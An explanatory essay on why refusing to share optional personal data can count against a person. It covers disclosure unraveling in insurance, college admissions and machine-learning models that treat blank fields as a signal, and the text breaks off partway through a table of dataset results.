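# Privacy Opt-Outs When the Refusal Itself Is Informative

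## Why declining to answer can count against a person

A privacy opt-out is a decision to withhold personal information that an insurer, lender, employer or AI system requests but does not require. The refusal reveals nothing new only when people's reasons for refusing are unrelated to the withheld information. If people with bad records refuse more often than people with good ones, a refusal is evidence of a bad record, and whoever receives it can act on that evidence.

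*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes a customer of the American car insurer Progressive whose car carried a monitor that logged driving time, speed and habits. If the customer drove little after midnight and seldom braked hard, Progressive took up to 25 percent off the premium at the end of the year. Now suppose that an insurer runs a similar program and one applicant declines the monitor. The insurer has no driving data on this applicant, but it knows the applicant passed up a chance at a discount, and it may suspect that careful drivers seldom do that.

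Every applicant to such an insurer must supply some *required information*, such as age and place of residence. The driving record is optional. A *sharer* supplies the optional item, and a *refuser* declines to. An insurer that concludes from the refusal that the withheld record is probably bad has drawn an *adverse inference*. Unlike an ordinary answer on a form, the driving record can be checked by the insurer, because the monitor takes the readings. This is *verifiable disclosure*, in which a person can withhold the information but cannot falsify it.

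Whether a person accepts monitoring can be informative even when the insurer receives none of the data. Peppet gives the example of DriveSmart, a program in which the insurer AnPac offered a discount to families who put a tracking device in a teenager's car. The device alerted the parents to speeding and unbuckled seat belts. AnPac never received the readings. It gave the discount because parents who agree to monitor their children's driving are, on the whole, a better risk.

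### What the refusal adds to a prediction

*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022), a machine-learning paper, describes the same problem in health insurance. Applicants give their age and state of residence, and may also agree to use a fitness app that reports on their physical condition. People who wear smartwatches tend to exercise more than others, so the insurer can guess at an applicant's fitness from whether they agreed to use the app.

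A little notation makes the point exact. Let E[cost | X] stand for the average yearly cost of people about whom the insurer knows X. Before the insurer offered any monitor or app, its best estimate for an applicant was

E[cost | required information].

After the offer, it can also take the refusal into account. Its best estimate for a refuser is then

E[cost | required information, refused].

These two numbers are equal if, among people with the same required information, refusers and sharers cost the same on average. Otherwise they differ, because the estimate from required information alone averages over both groups. Suppose 40 of 100 similar applicants share and cost $300 a year on average, while the 60 who refuse cost $800 on average. The estimate from required information alone is then $600 (0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $800), and taking refusal into account raises it by $200 for every refuser.

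Declining does not always count against a person. If careful drivers were the people who most disliked monitors, declining one would lower the estimate. Turning down a monitor also does not make anyone drive worse. Leemann and colleagues assume in their model that if an insurer knew both the required information and the optional fact, the person's decision to share or not would have no further bearing on cost. The refusal is useful to the insurer only as a stand-in for the missing fact. A refuser may therefore have a complaint even against an estimate that is accurate on average, because the insurer is using the refusal to infer, roughly, what the person chose not to share.

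### Three standards for honoring an opt-out

An insurer that says customers are free to refuse could be committing itself to any of three easily confused standards.

*No-collection* means that the insurer neither fits a monitor nor obtains the same readings some other way. An insurer can keep this promise and still charge refusers based on E[cost | required information, refused], their expected cost given the required information and the fact that they refused. AnPac collected no data from anybody and still priced families by whether they had agreed to a monitor.

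*No-inference* means the insurer does not use the refusal as evidence. It prices a refuser at E[cost | required information], the figure it would use if it knew only the person's age, address and other required details.

*No-detriment* concerns the outcome: the refuser is no worse off than if the insurer had never offered sharing in the first place.

No-inference does not guarantee no-detriment. An insurer that draws no conclusion from a refusal has no reason to penalize it, but if the insurer gives sharers generous discounts and funds them by raising its general rate, refusers pay more than they did before the program. An insurer can also violate no-inference without changing a refuser's premium, by marking the person in its files as a probable bad driver.

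Leemann and colleagues make two separate objections to insurers that draw conclusions from a refusal to share data. The first is that the insurer infers private facts without the person's consent. The second is that people who refuse pay a higher premium than they would have under an older model that used only their required information. In this account, people who refuse accept that their price will be less accurate than a sharer's, but not that they will also be systematically disadvantaged.

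### One hundred applicants

A simple example shows how much a refusal can cost a person. Suppose 100 car insurance applicants have the same required information (age, town, and kind of car) but drive differently. They fall into five groups of 20, and the insurer's expected yearly cost per person is $200 in the safest group, then $400, $600, $800, and $1,000 in the most dangerous. Every applicant knows which group they belong to, but the insurer knows only that the five groups exist and how large they are. For simplicity, the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, with no profit or overhead.

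Without driving data the insurer cannot tell the applicants apart, and it charges everybody the average, $600.

The insurer then makes an offer. Anyone who shares a driving record will pay the expected cost of their own group, and everyone else will pay the *silent price*, the average cost of the people who decline. At first, nobody has shared a record, so the silent price is still $600.

Drivers in the $200 and $400 groups save money immediately by sharing, so they share. Drivers in the $600 group would pay $600 either way and stay silent for now. The silent drivers now come from the $600, $800 and $1,000 groups, and their average cost is $800. The insurer has to cover its costs, so it raises the price for silent drivers to $800.

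The $600 group was indifferent before, but silence now costs its members $200 a year, so they share as well. Only the $800 and $1,000 groups are still silent, and the silent price rises to their average of $900. The $800 drivers can now save $100 by sharing, so they do. That leaves only the 20 costliest drivers silent, and they pay $1,000 whether or not they share.

Economists call this chain *unraveling*. The table shows the price each group paid before the offer and the price it pays after the chain ends.

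| Expected yearly cost | Price before the offer | Price after | Change | Shares data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $600 | $200 | −$400 | yes |
| $400 | $600 | $400 | −$200 | yes |
| $600 | $600 | $600 | none | yes |
| $800 | $600 | $800 | +$200 | yes |
| $1,000 | $600 | $1,000 | +$400 | no |

The insurer takes in $60,000 a year before and after. All that has happened to the money is that $12,000 of the yearly bill has moved from the 40 safest drivers to the 40 most dangerous. Many people will find that fair, and the example does leave out one possible benefit, which is that people may drive better when a device is watching them. (Peppet's Progressive customer said as much, though that is one man talking to a reporter.)

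In the middle of the table, the $600 drivers have given up their driving records and received nothing for it. The $800 drivers made the right choice by sharing, given what everyone else was doing, yet they are $200 worse off than if the insurer had never made the offer. Nobody forced them, and each time the insurer raised the price for drivers who didn't share, it was responding correctly to who was left in that group. The insurer has respected the 20 refusers' choice and holds no driving data on them, but it charges them exactly what it would if it had their full records.

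With these applicants, the chain could not have stopped partway. Suppose that people with different costs stayed silent together. The insurer would charge them their average, and anyone who cost less than that would do better to share. So a silent group can last only if all its members cost the same, and they must be the costliest applicants. If they were all $800 drivers, for example, the silent price would be $800, and the $1,000 drivers would rather join them than share.

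### Where the argument comes from

Economists first worked this out for sellers of goods. *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) gave the early version, and Peppet traces a standard textbook example to it. A seller has a crate of oranges. The buyer knows it holds at most 100 but cannot open it before it ships, because the oranges would rot. The law forbids lying about the count but doesn't require the seller to reveal it. A seller with 100 oranges will say so. A seller with 99 then has a reason to speak up too, because the buyer cannot tell a silent seller with 99 from one with fewer. The same reasoning applies at each lower count, down to the seller with a single orange.

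Grossman (1981) generalized the result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, which asks whether the law needs to make sellers disclose information as well as forbid them to lie. He thought the answer was fairly obvious when many sellers compete, since good sellers will disclose to stand out from bad ones. The harder case is a monopolist who will never see the customer again and so is tempted to hide a product's poor quality. Grossman showed that even this seller does best to reveal everything, because a buyer who reasons correctly will assume the worst quality consistent with whatever the seller has said. If a label reads "at least six apples", the buyer will infer that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If the box has no label, the buyer will infer that it is empty.

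Grossman also insisted that the buyer can reason this way without past experience of sellers, just by asking who would want to stay silent. So the rounds in the insurance example are only a convenient way to tell the story. An insurer with no statistics on refusers could think the whole chain through and set the silent price at $1,000 on the first day of its program. An insurer can draw an adverse inference either by counting how much past refusers have cost or by working out from people's incentives who the refusers must be.

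Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently reached the same conclusion with a model he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that grows with the amount sold. He may report or conceal each piece but cannot misstate any. The buyer uses the report to judge the product's quality and decide how much to buy. Milgrom proved that in every reasonable equilibrium (a state in which neither party could do better by changing course), the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer. The proof again uses the averaging argument. A salesman never settles for a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would, so no product gets less credit than it deserves. Because a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, no product can get more credit than it deserves either.

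Milgrom noticed another equilibrium, in which the buyer resolves to ignore whatever the salesman reports and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. He set it aside as unreasonable because the buyer would not stick to the resolution. Given precise proof that the product is excellent, the buyer would want to buy more of it. Similarly, an insurer that promises to charge every refuser $600 whatever happens will have a financial reason to break that promise once the safe drivers have left the silent group. The promise therefore probably needs to be enforced by something other than the insurer's own interest.

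### What the theorem takes for granted

Full unraveling depends on several conditions, and the 100 applicants satisfy all of them only because the example makes them do so.

For a refusal to count against someone, the facts must be checkable. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which no patient can test. A monitor in the car makes a person's driving easier to check. Asking applicants on a form whether they drive carefully would not, since everyone would say yes.

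Disclosure must also involve no expense, no nuisance from the device, and no dislike of being watched. The example leaves out drivers from the $200 group who refuse because monitoring feels like an intrusion. Such people surely exist, and at the end of the chain they would pay $1,000.

For a refusal to count against a person, the receiver has to know that the person has information to withhold, and then suspect the worst. Milgrom points out that this is a strong assumption, since his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An insurer that makes everyone the same offer comes close to meeting this assumption, because it can see who declined. It comes less close if some applicants have no clear idea how well they drive.

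Finally, everybody has to agree on which answers are good. Grossman ranks products by what buyers would pay for them, and in Milgrom's model buyers always prefer higher quality. Insurance meets this condition because insurers always prefer customers who cost less to cover, and all the applicants know it. A job applicant's plan to move abroad in two years fits less well. It might put off one employer and please another, so silence about it is not clearly a good or bad sign.

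Unraveling can be incomplete when these conditions are relaxed. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), which restates the classic result, mentions disclosure costs and doubt about whether the silent party has any information. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), however, a cost must be fairly large to rule out full unraveling.

### Posner's and Peppet's use of it

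In 1978, Richard Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago who later became a federal judge, argued in *An Economic Theory of Privacy* that the law has little reason to help people hide discreditable facts about themselves. We don't let sellers misdescribe their goods, and people, he wrote, "sell" themselves too, to employers, lenders and prospective spouses. On this view, a worker who conceals a serious health problem from an employer is like a home seller who keeps quiet about a defect in the house. Posner thought that concealing material facts mostly serves to mislead. He did want to protect private conversation, because people who feared eavesdroppers would talk less freely and less usefully. He would also have protected people from being seen naked, since that kind of modesty misleads nobody.

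That argument is about whether protecting such secrets is desirable. Twenty years later, in a dictionary entry that Peppet quotes, Posner argued that protecting them is also futile. People who are above average in any valued attribute have a reason to show it. Others then have to do the same, so the discreditable facts come out even where the law lets everyone keep them private. Posner allowed two exceptions, when signals are easy to fake and when disclosure is costly for reasons unrelated to the wish to conceal. In these cases, the theorem's conditions that facts can be checked and disclosure is free do not hold.

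The futility argument seems right about laws that only give each person a right to withhold. All 100 applicants have that right, and the $800 group still has to share. The argument has much less force against a law that controls what the insurer may do with a refusal. If the insurer cannot raise the price for drivers who stay silent, the $600 drivers have no reason to share, and the chain of disclosures would not start. Posner's 1978 argument would still be a reason to doubt that such a law is wise.

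Peppet accepted the mechanism but drew a different lesson. He thought the problem had been mostly theoretical when Posner raised it, because verifying facts about a person was expensive. A lender had to telephone references and check records, so it was cheaper to buy old data and sort people by it. But monitors and online records were making verified information cheap to share. Peppet imagined a "personal prospectus", a collection of a person's certified records that a bank or employer could consult with a click, and asked what people would think of someone who kept theirs closed.

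He was criticizing the remedy that privacy scholars most often proposed, giving individuals more control over their data. Under unraveling, he wrote, "that control is itself the undoing of their privacy." A firm that needs permission to get the data can reward people who agree and draw conclusions about those who don't. One of his examples is Global Rainmakers, a company that was installing iris scanners across the city of León in Mexico. In the first stage, scanning was compulsory for convicted criminals, and the company expected everyone else to volunteer for the convenience. Its chief development officer explained that once masses of people had joined, opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than taking part. Agreement means less when people who refuse look as if they have something to hide. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for the legal website Jotwell in 2012, thought that it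 undercut the whole model of notice and consent, in which a use of data is acceptable so long as the person agreed to it.

Peppet also noticed how much depends on what a firm calls its prices. Car rental companies were sued for using trackers to charge customers a penalty for misusing the car. He thought it quite possible that nobody would have sued if the companies had offered a discount for good behavior instead. With the 100 applicants, a reward and a penalty differ almost only in name. Once the silent price has reached $1,000, the insurer can truthfully advertise savings of up to 80 percent for people who share their driving data, even though nobody paid $1,000 before the program began.

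Peppet thought that unraveling has natural limits and that law could add others, through rules against asking for information, disclosing it or using it, so unlike Posner he did not conclude that privacy was finished. He was also forecasting, since Progressive's program had only about ten thousand customers at the time and the fitness trackers that worried him did not yet send data to health insurers. By the time Leemann and colleagues wrote, large health insurers in Australia were running app programs of the kind in their example.

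## What keeps a refusal ambiguous

In the chain that left the 20 costliest drivers paying $1,000, sharing was free, every driver had a record to share, and everyone worked through all the arithmetic. None of these conditions fully holds for real people and firms. Each failure leaves some cheaper drivers among those who refuse, so the insurer has less reason to assume that a refuser is one of the costliest.

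### When sharing costs something

Suppose every driver would pay $150 a year to avoid having a monitor in the car. That $150 is a *disclosure cost*, the cost to a person of sharing information apart from its effect on the decision about them. Drivers will then share only if doing so cuts their annual premium by more than $150.

The first rounds run as they did when sharing was free. The $200, $400 and $600 drivers each save at least $200 by sharing, so the silent price still climbs to $900. This time the $800 drivers stay silent, because sharing would save them $100 and cost them $150 in annoyance.

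The insurer can no longer tell whether a driver who refuses is a $1,000 driver or an $800 driver. The $1,000 drivers pay $100 less than they would if sharing were free, and the $800 drivers pay $100 more. The $600 drivers are worse off than before the offer, since they pay the same premium and also put up with the monitor. Across the 60 sharers, the annoyance amounts to a loss of $9,000 a year, which, unlike the premiums, nobody receives.

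Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) built this kind of fixed cost into models of disclosure. In the business version, a company may have to pay someone to verify its news, or may fear what competitors and regulators will do with it. In the insurance example, though, any cost below $100 leaves the $800 drivers still willing to share, so the chain runs to the end as before. Peppet argued that verified records were becoming cheap to share. Through MyBackgroundCheck.com, one of his examples, tenants and job applicants could send a landlord or employer a criminal record, eviction history or drug test. As sharing gets cheaper and easier, its cost is less likely to stop the chain.

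In the $150 example, $900 is not the only price that can last, because the price affects which drivers stay silent. Suppose the insurer charges silent drivers $1,000 from the first day. The $800 drivers then prefer to share, since $800 plus $150 of annoyance is less than $1,000. Only the most costly drivers stay silent, so $1,000 is exactly the right price for them.

*Random Disclosure Costs* analyzes a similar case, in which a company decides whether to publish news about its value. Disclosure costs 3 units, and investors could settle on a value of about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8 for a company that stays silent. In the paper, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu argue that the highest of these values is the one to expect. If investors settled on either lower value, a silent company could announce that its silence should be read as implying the highest one. Exactly the companies that would gain from that reading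 would make the announcement, so investors would be right to believe it.

This works less well for drivers, who have no obvious way to announce anything to an insurer. Competition might have the same effect. If one insurer charges silent drivers $1,000, a rival can offer $925 with no monitor. Both the $800 and the $1,000 drivers would switch, and at an average cost of $900 the rival would make an average of $25 per driver. With few rivals, an insurer that started with a high price for silent drivers might never see any evidence that a lower one was possible.

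### People who have nothing to show

Dye (1985) gave a different reason for silence. Some people don't have the information and cannot prove that they lack it. Suppose half the drivers in each group have cars too old to take a monitor, and the insurer cannot check this. Those 50 people will be silent whatever happens.

Among the other 50, the $200 and $400 drivers share first, which raises the silent price from $600 to $675. The $600 drivers with newer cars then share, which raises it to about $686. The price stops rising there because an $800 driver who could share would rather pay $686. The silent group now has 70 people, of whom 50 have nothing to show and 20 are hiding a bad record.

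The arithmetic would be the same if those 50 had usable records but would never share them. *Random Disclosure Costs* treats the two cases as one by giving people who cannot disclose an infinite disclosure cost and everyone else a cost of zero. All that matters to the insurer is how many people are silent for reasons unrelated to their driving.

| Share of each group that never shares | Silent price | Rise over the original $600 |
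|---|---|---|
| none | $1,000 | $400 |
| 10 percent | $857 | $257 |
| 50 percent | $686 | $86 |
| 90 percent | $613 | $13 |

A refusal therefore carries less information when more people refuse for reasons unrelated to the withheld fact. Even a few such people help the others who refuse a good deal, though partly at their own expense. If half the drivers never share, a $200 driver with an old car pays $686, the same as a $1,000 driver who could have shared.

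The silent price in the table never drops below $600. As long as people share only to save money, every sharer costs less than the silent price, so those who refuse must cost more on average than drivers as a whole. Honest reasons for refusing can make a refusal a weaker sign of high cost, but they cannot make it a sign of low cost. That would require some costly drivers to share for another reason, such as a gift card or a liking for gadgets.

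If every company faced the same fixed cost of disclosure, none would publish news below a certain level. Yet in 19,060 yearly observations of American-style earnings forecasts, Bertomeu and colleagues found plenty of bad news that companies had volunteered. They estimated that the spread in disclosure costs across companies was more than twice the average cost, which implies that some companies gained from disclosing even when the news was poor.

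During the Covid pandemic, college applicants who had no test scores could not prove it. Many test centers had closed, and most American colleges had stopped requiring scores on the SAT and ACT, the two standard entrance exams. Higher Ed Dive reported research finding that, among students who had taken the SAT, those in areas with substantial shutdowns were more likely to withhold their scores than those in places that reopened quickly. The researchers suggested that the students may have expected colleges to assume they had been unable to take the test.

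### A taste for privacy and a fear of the consequences

The $150 in the example stood for dislike of the monitor, and that dislike had nothing to do with how the person drove. The wish to avoid a higher premium has everything to do with it. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, set out to measure the two separately. An *intrinsic* preference is a taste for keeping something private, whatever the firm would do with it. An *instrumental* preference is the money a person expects to lose once the firm knows, so it changes whenever the firm changes its prices, and it is negative for anyone who would gain. A person shares when

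payment for sharing > intrinsic preference + instrumental preference.

An $800 driver facing a silent price of $900 gets no payment and has an intrinsic preference of $150 and an instrumental preference of −$100. These total $50, so the driver refuses.

This is hard to measure because people who refuse to share their data also keep it from researchers. Lin therefore collected the data first. Participants completed a survey presented as market research on smartwatches, which included questions on income, children and race and let them answer "prefer not to say". A new screen then asked whether they would share each answer with a smartwatch maker, which was fictitious. Each answer they shared could add one percentage point to their chance of winning a gift card. For a random subset of participants, the chance also rose if the data showed a high income or a plan to buy a digital device, and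 fell if not. Comparing this group with the rest isolates the instrumental preference. After cleaning, the data covered 2,583 people.

Without payment, no more than half of the participants shared any given item. An average payment of 33 cents per item raised sharing by about 20 percentage points. Lin estimated that the average intrinsic preference for privacy ranged from $0.14 for gender to $2.37 for information about a person's children. Individuals varied widely, so although the average for a complete demographic profile was about $10, a firm would have had to pay almost $30 per person to get nearly everyone's.

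Whether refusers were the people with something to hide depended on the question. When the reward favored likely buyers, they were overrepresented in the shared data, as unraveling predicts, though the evidence was marginal (p = 0.065). High earners, by contrast, gained most from sharing their income but also disliked sharing it most, and the two effects roughly canceled out. When Lin simulated a firm that assigned every refuser the lowest income in the data, the firm greatly overestimated how many of its customers were poor.

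Lin also asked what a smartwatch seller would gain by taking refusals into account in its prices. With everyone's data, the most profitable price averaged about $199. A pricing model that ignored refusals set an average price of $179, and one that included them set an average of $194, so refusing was informative about the average customer. But profit hardly improved. The seller earned $2,441 less per thousand customers than with full data when it ignored refusals and $2,384 less when it used them, a difference well within the margin of error. Knowing who refused didn't help the seller tell refusers apart from one another.

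An insurer's surcharge on people who refuse could be right on average and wrong for most of those who pay it. The insurer could still charge it, because it needs the average to be right to cover its costs and can tolerate overcharging some people and undercharging others.

I would not apply Lin's dollar figures to insurance. Sharing a record there can be worth hundreds of dollars, so the few dollars' reluctance people feel over a survey answer would not stop anyone. A device that logs every trip is presumably more intrusive, and one estimate of the average cost of monitoring for American drivers is $93.

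### What people do in the laboratory

A refuser can also benefit when the receiver isn't suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Players were also asked about their beliefs. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and those who expected receivers to be lenient about silence withheld more. On average, the senders were right about this. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses.

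The proviso about feedback matters for insurance. If an insurer charges silent drivers $700 without inferring anything from their silence, the $600 drivers share their data and the 40 drivers in the top two groups stay silent. Those 40 cost $900 each, so the insurer loses $8,000 in the first year. It can respond to that loss without reasoning about why drivers stay silent.

Three economists ran a different experiment at the Technical University Berlin in 2011, with no human employers who could be fooled. The 204 participants played workers in groups of six, each with a different productivity. Revealing it cost 100 units. A worker who revealed earned their own productivity minus that cost, and a worker who kept quiet earned the true average productivity of everyone who kept quiet.

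People still revealed less than the theory predicts. In one version the six productivities were 200, 448, 510, 551, 582 and 607, and everyone except the worker at 200 should have revealed. That is 83 percent of the group, but only 62 percent revealed. The figure fell to 53 percent when the instructions described productivity as health and the disclosure as a health certificate, though nobody's real health was involved. Most mistakes were failures to reveal. In the health version, workers who should have revealed kept quiet 34 percent of the time, while workers who should have kept quiet revealed only 6 percent of the time.

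One explanation is that deciding whether to reveal can take a lot of thought. The worker at 607 gains by revealing under almost any assumption about what the others do. The worker at 448 gains only if all four workers above reveal, and must work out that they will. About a third of the people in that position did reveal. Choices moved toward the theory's prediction over the 15 rounds, and in the neutral version more than 90 percent matched it by the end.

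The players had to decide all at once, which is harder than the situation of a customer who can see today's silent price. An $800 driver who knows roughly how they drive and sees a bill for $900 doesn't have to imagine what anyone else is thinking. So unraveling may well go further outside the laboratory than in it. (Experimenters have also tested how people judge job applicants who decline to answer, where dislike of the applicant may come into it as well as calculation.)

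### Test scores that colleges never saw

Test-optional admissions come closer to a full trial of the argument, with real stakes and checkable scores. Applicants must report their grades and high school but can withhold their test score. *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023) models a student who submits a score only if it is higher than the value the college assigns to a missing one. That value corresponds to the silent price. The college can vary it with the rest of the application, and the student has to guess what it is.

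Many test takers withheld their scores, though nearly all would have reported them if everybody had reasoned perfectly and colleges had assumed the worst about those who didn't. Chen and Jin (2025), in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores*, cite figures showing that the share of applicants who reported an SAT score fell from 73 percent in the 2019–20 season to 40 percent a year later, as colleges dropped the requirement. At the University of Texas at Austin, 42 percent of applicants for fall 2024 reported a score. The median SAT score was 1420 among those who reported and 1160 among those who did not. Students who had withheld scores also tended to earn lower first-year grades and fewer credits, according to an article from Georgetown University.

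But some applicants who withheld their scores had excellent ones. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) studies Dartmouth College, a highly selective university where 46 percent of applicants in 2021 and 2022 asked admissions officers not to use their scores. Many students send their scores to colleges on the day of the test and change their minds later, so the researchers could see about 5,000 of these 26,000 applicants' scores, which admissions officers had not seen. They compared applicants with similar scores who had and had not reported them.

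Among high scorers from less advantaged backgrounds, 10.2 percent of those who reported their scores were admitted, against 2.9 percent of those who didn't. Less advantaged meant being in the first generation of the family to go to college, attending one of the most deprived high schools, or living in a neighborhood with below-average income. Some applicants were turned down after withholding scores of 1450 or 1500, according to KQED's *Dartmouth will again require SAT, ACT scores. Other colleges won't necessarily follow*.

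I think the direction of this result is believable, but its exact size is less so. Applicants who hid a good score may have had weaker applications in other respects, and the method assumes that applicants with the 5,000 visible scores were typical of those with similar backgrounds who hid similar scores. About 40 percent of applicants with a 1400 submitted it, whatever their background. But Dartmouth reads scores in context, and a 1400 is far more impressive from a small rural school where three quarters of students score below 1200. Applicants who withheld such scores seem to have compared themselves with the typical Dartmouth applicant, when the college was comparing them with their classmates. Dartmouth had no way to know that they had withheld their scores because of this misjudgment.

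Chen and Jin reproduced the effect of context in a laboratory. Over 50 rounds, participants received a private score from 1 to 5 and a public record, also from 1 to 5, that tended to match it. A computer playing the college admitted the half with the highest apparent total. When the college took a harsh view of missing scores, 90 percent of participants with a middling score of 3 and the worst public record reported their score, against 21 percent of those with the same score and the best record. Both figures were lower when the college was more lenient. Participants with a good record could withhold a middling score and let the college assume that it matched the record.

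Insurance should work similarly. A careful 19-year-old has much more to gain from a driving monitor than a careful 50-year-old, because the insurer already expects the older driver to be cheap to insure. The drivers who lose most by refusing are careful drivers in groups with high average risk.

### A firm with millions of records

Once the firm can measure what a refusal means, how much protection is left depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

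Ambiguity that comes from the firm's own ignorance won't last. Suppose yearly claims have a standard deviation of $3,000 across drivers. With the 70 silent drivers of the earlier example, the insurer's estimate of their average cost would be off by about $360 in a typical year, so it could not distinguish $686 from $600. With a million silent drivers, the typical error is $3, and the insurer can look up what refusers cost.

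A refusal stays ambiguous, even with plenty of data, when people refuse for a real mixture of reasons. If half of all drivers refuse for reasons unrelated to their driving, an insurer with a million records will find that refusers cost $686 on average, not $1,000. Good data would keep the insurer from assuming the worst about refusers, but it would also ensure that they paid the extra $86.

Such a firm would next try to sort the refusers, charging higher prices to people who are hiding something than to people who object on principle. Lin's results suggest that this is hard, because willingness to share was only weakly correlated with any single trait in the survey (between −0.11 and 0.13). A firm that also held years of purchases or location data might do better, but Lin's study can't show whether it would.

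An easier way to make refusals more informative is to make sharing more pleasant. An insurer can replace the device with a phone app, shorten the trial period, or pay a small reward for signing up, and many people who refused out of mild distaste will agree. If this cut the proportion of drivers who never share from half to a tenth, the silent price in the example would rise from $686 to $857, even though the remaining refusers would drive no worse than before.

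## How AI systems read a blank field

An insurer can end up charging refusers more without considering them. If it trains a machine-learning program on last year's records to predict each customer's cost, the program can learn to treat a refusal as a sign of higher cost without being instructed to.

### How a model learns the penalty

At the first round of the chain, the $200 and $400 groups had shared their records and the other 60 of the 100 drivers had not. Suppose the monitor reports only how many times a driver brakes hard in a month, and that this count is 2 in the $200 group, 4 in the $400 group, and so on up to 10 in the $1,000 group. The insurer's file then has a count for 40 drivers, a blank for 60, and last year's claims for all 100.

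An empty box is a *missing value*. Most prediction software needs a number there, so whoever prepares the data fills it with a stand-in, usually zero or the average or median of the values other people supplied. This is called *imputation*. Many data preparers also add a column that flags the box as missing. Some decision-tree programs accept the blank and use the data to choose which branch to send it down. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on estimating credit risk, fills blank numbers in old applications to the lender LendingClub with the median and adds a "missing" flag, and mentions this only as a routine step.

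The program then adjusts its formula to bring the predictions as close as possible to past costs, usually by minimizing the average squared error. For people the formula cannot tell apart, the best single prediction is their average cost. The 60 refusers cost $800 on average. Predicting $600 for them instead of $800 raises their average squared error by 40,000 (200 × 200), so fitting moves the prediction to $800 if the formula allows it.

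That depends on the encoding and on how flexible the formula is. The table shows what a refuser would pay under a straight-line formula relating cost to the braking count, and under a decision tree. The tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions about the count and charges each group its average cost.

| What stands in the empty box | Straight line | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| zero | $750 | $800 |
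| the sharers' average, which is 3 | $600 | $800 |
| the sharers' average, plus a "missing" flag | $800 | $800 |
| nothing | cannot be fitted | $800 |

If blanks are filled with zeros, refusers look like drivers who never brake hard but are expensive to insure. The straight line therefore slopes the wrong way, so drivers who brake hard twice a month pay $500 while those who do so four times pay $250. If blanks are filled with averages, refusers pay the same $600 as before the program, but only because a straight line cannot bend in the middle, and every sharer pays $300 too much. An insurer would notice that and look for a better formula. The simplest improvement is the flag, which lets the line fit the sharers exactly and add a $500 surcharge for a blank.

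A model like this goes out of date as soon as the insurer uses it, because the $800 price leads some refusers to share their data. Retraining it each year would take the 100 drivers through the rest of the chain, without anyone at the insurer having to reason about why people stay silent.

### When a blank says nothing

Statisticians classify blanks by their cause, following Donald Rubin's work in 1976. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) gives the usual three definitions, illustrated here with drivers. Values are *missing completely at random* if, say, a faulty server loses every tenth record. They are *missing at random*, a confusing name, if the chance of a blank depends only on things the insurer already knows. For example, older drivers might refuse more often than younger ones, but refusers drive like everyone else their age. Values are *missing not at random*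 if the chance of a blank depends on the withheld value itself or on something else the insurer cannot see, as when people refuse because they brake hard.

For a model that fits the past perfectly, the surcharge on a refuser has an exact size:

E[cost | required information, refused] − E[cost | required information] = Cov(cost, refusal) / P(refusal),

where both quantities on the right are measured among people with the same required information. The covariance, Cov, is positive when costlier people refuse more often. For the 100 drivers it is 120, and 60 percent of them refuse, so the surcharge is 120 / 0.6 = $200. If the blanks are missing at random, the covariance is zero and so is the surcharge. Leemann and colleagues prove the same point by another route: a perfect model then treats refusers fairly without any correction.

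When data are missing not at random, it is hard to fill in the blanks correctly because nothing in the file shows the withheld values. But an insurer can still use a model to predict the cost of customers who refuse to share their driving records, because it has their claims.

Real models are imperfect and can treat refusers differently even when their blanks carry no information. If half the drivers in every group refused at random and the insurer entered zeros for them, the straight-line model would price them at about $508, a $92 discount unrelated to their driving. Small samples cause errors too. In a five-customer example from Leemann and colleagues, three people have the same state and insurance plan. Two shared their fitness scores and cost $3,000 and $5,000, and the one who refused cost $64,000. A flexible enough model would price the next refuser with that state and plan at $64,000,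 while a model without the fitness field would price them at $24,000.

### Why deleting the flag does not help

As the table shows, the decision tree doesn't need the "missing" column to identify refusers, so an insurer that deletes the column to stop penalizing them may still do so. No sharer has a braking count of exactly 3, so a 3 marks a refuser as reliably as the flag did, and the tree can isolate that value with two splits. Leemann and colleagues raise this objection to the general idea of achieving fairness by leaving out a sensitive column.

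Larger files make the stand-in a little harder to spot, since some real drivers will have a count near the average. But a monitor usually reports several readings, and a refuser's are all blank. If a driver's speed, mileage and braking are all exactly average, to the last decimal place, they are almost certainly stand-ins.

The insurer could instead give each refuser a count drawn at random from the sharers' counts, so that half get a 2 and half a 4. Then no value would identify a refuser. But this makes the field less useful to the people who shared, because the 20 drivers who really brake twice a month are now grouped with 30 refusers who have the same number. The group's average cost is $560, so a driver who costs $200 and shared a good record would pay $560.

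### How large the penalty is in practice

Leemann and colleagues measured the effect on eight datasets. For each, they trained two random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One left out the optional field, and the other included it, with zero entered for every blank. They then compared the two models' predictions for the people whose field was blank. In all five datasets with yes-or-no predictions, the favorable answer was less common for these people when the model included the field.

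| Dataset and prediction | Withheld field | Favorable, field never used | Favorable, field used |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: reoffending within two years | number of prior offenses | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| Diabetes | glucose reading | 60.3% | 45.2% |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | education | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Horse colic | appearance of abdominal fluid | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Water treatment plant | oxygen demand | 87.1% | 84.5% |

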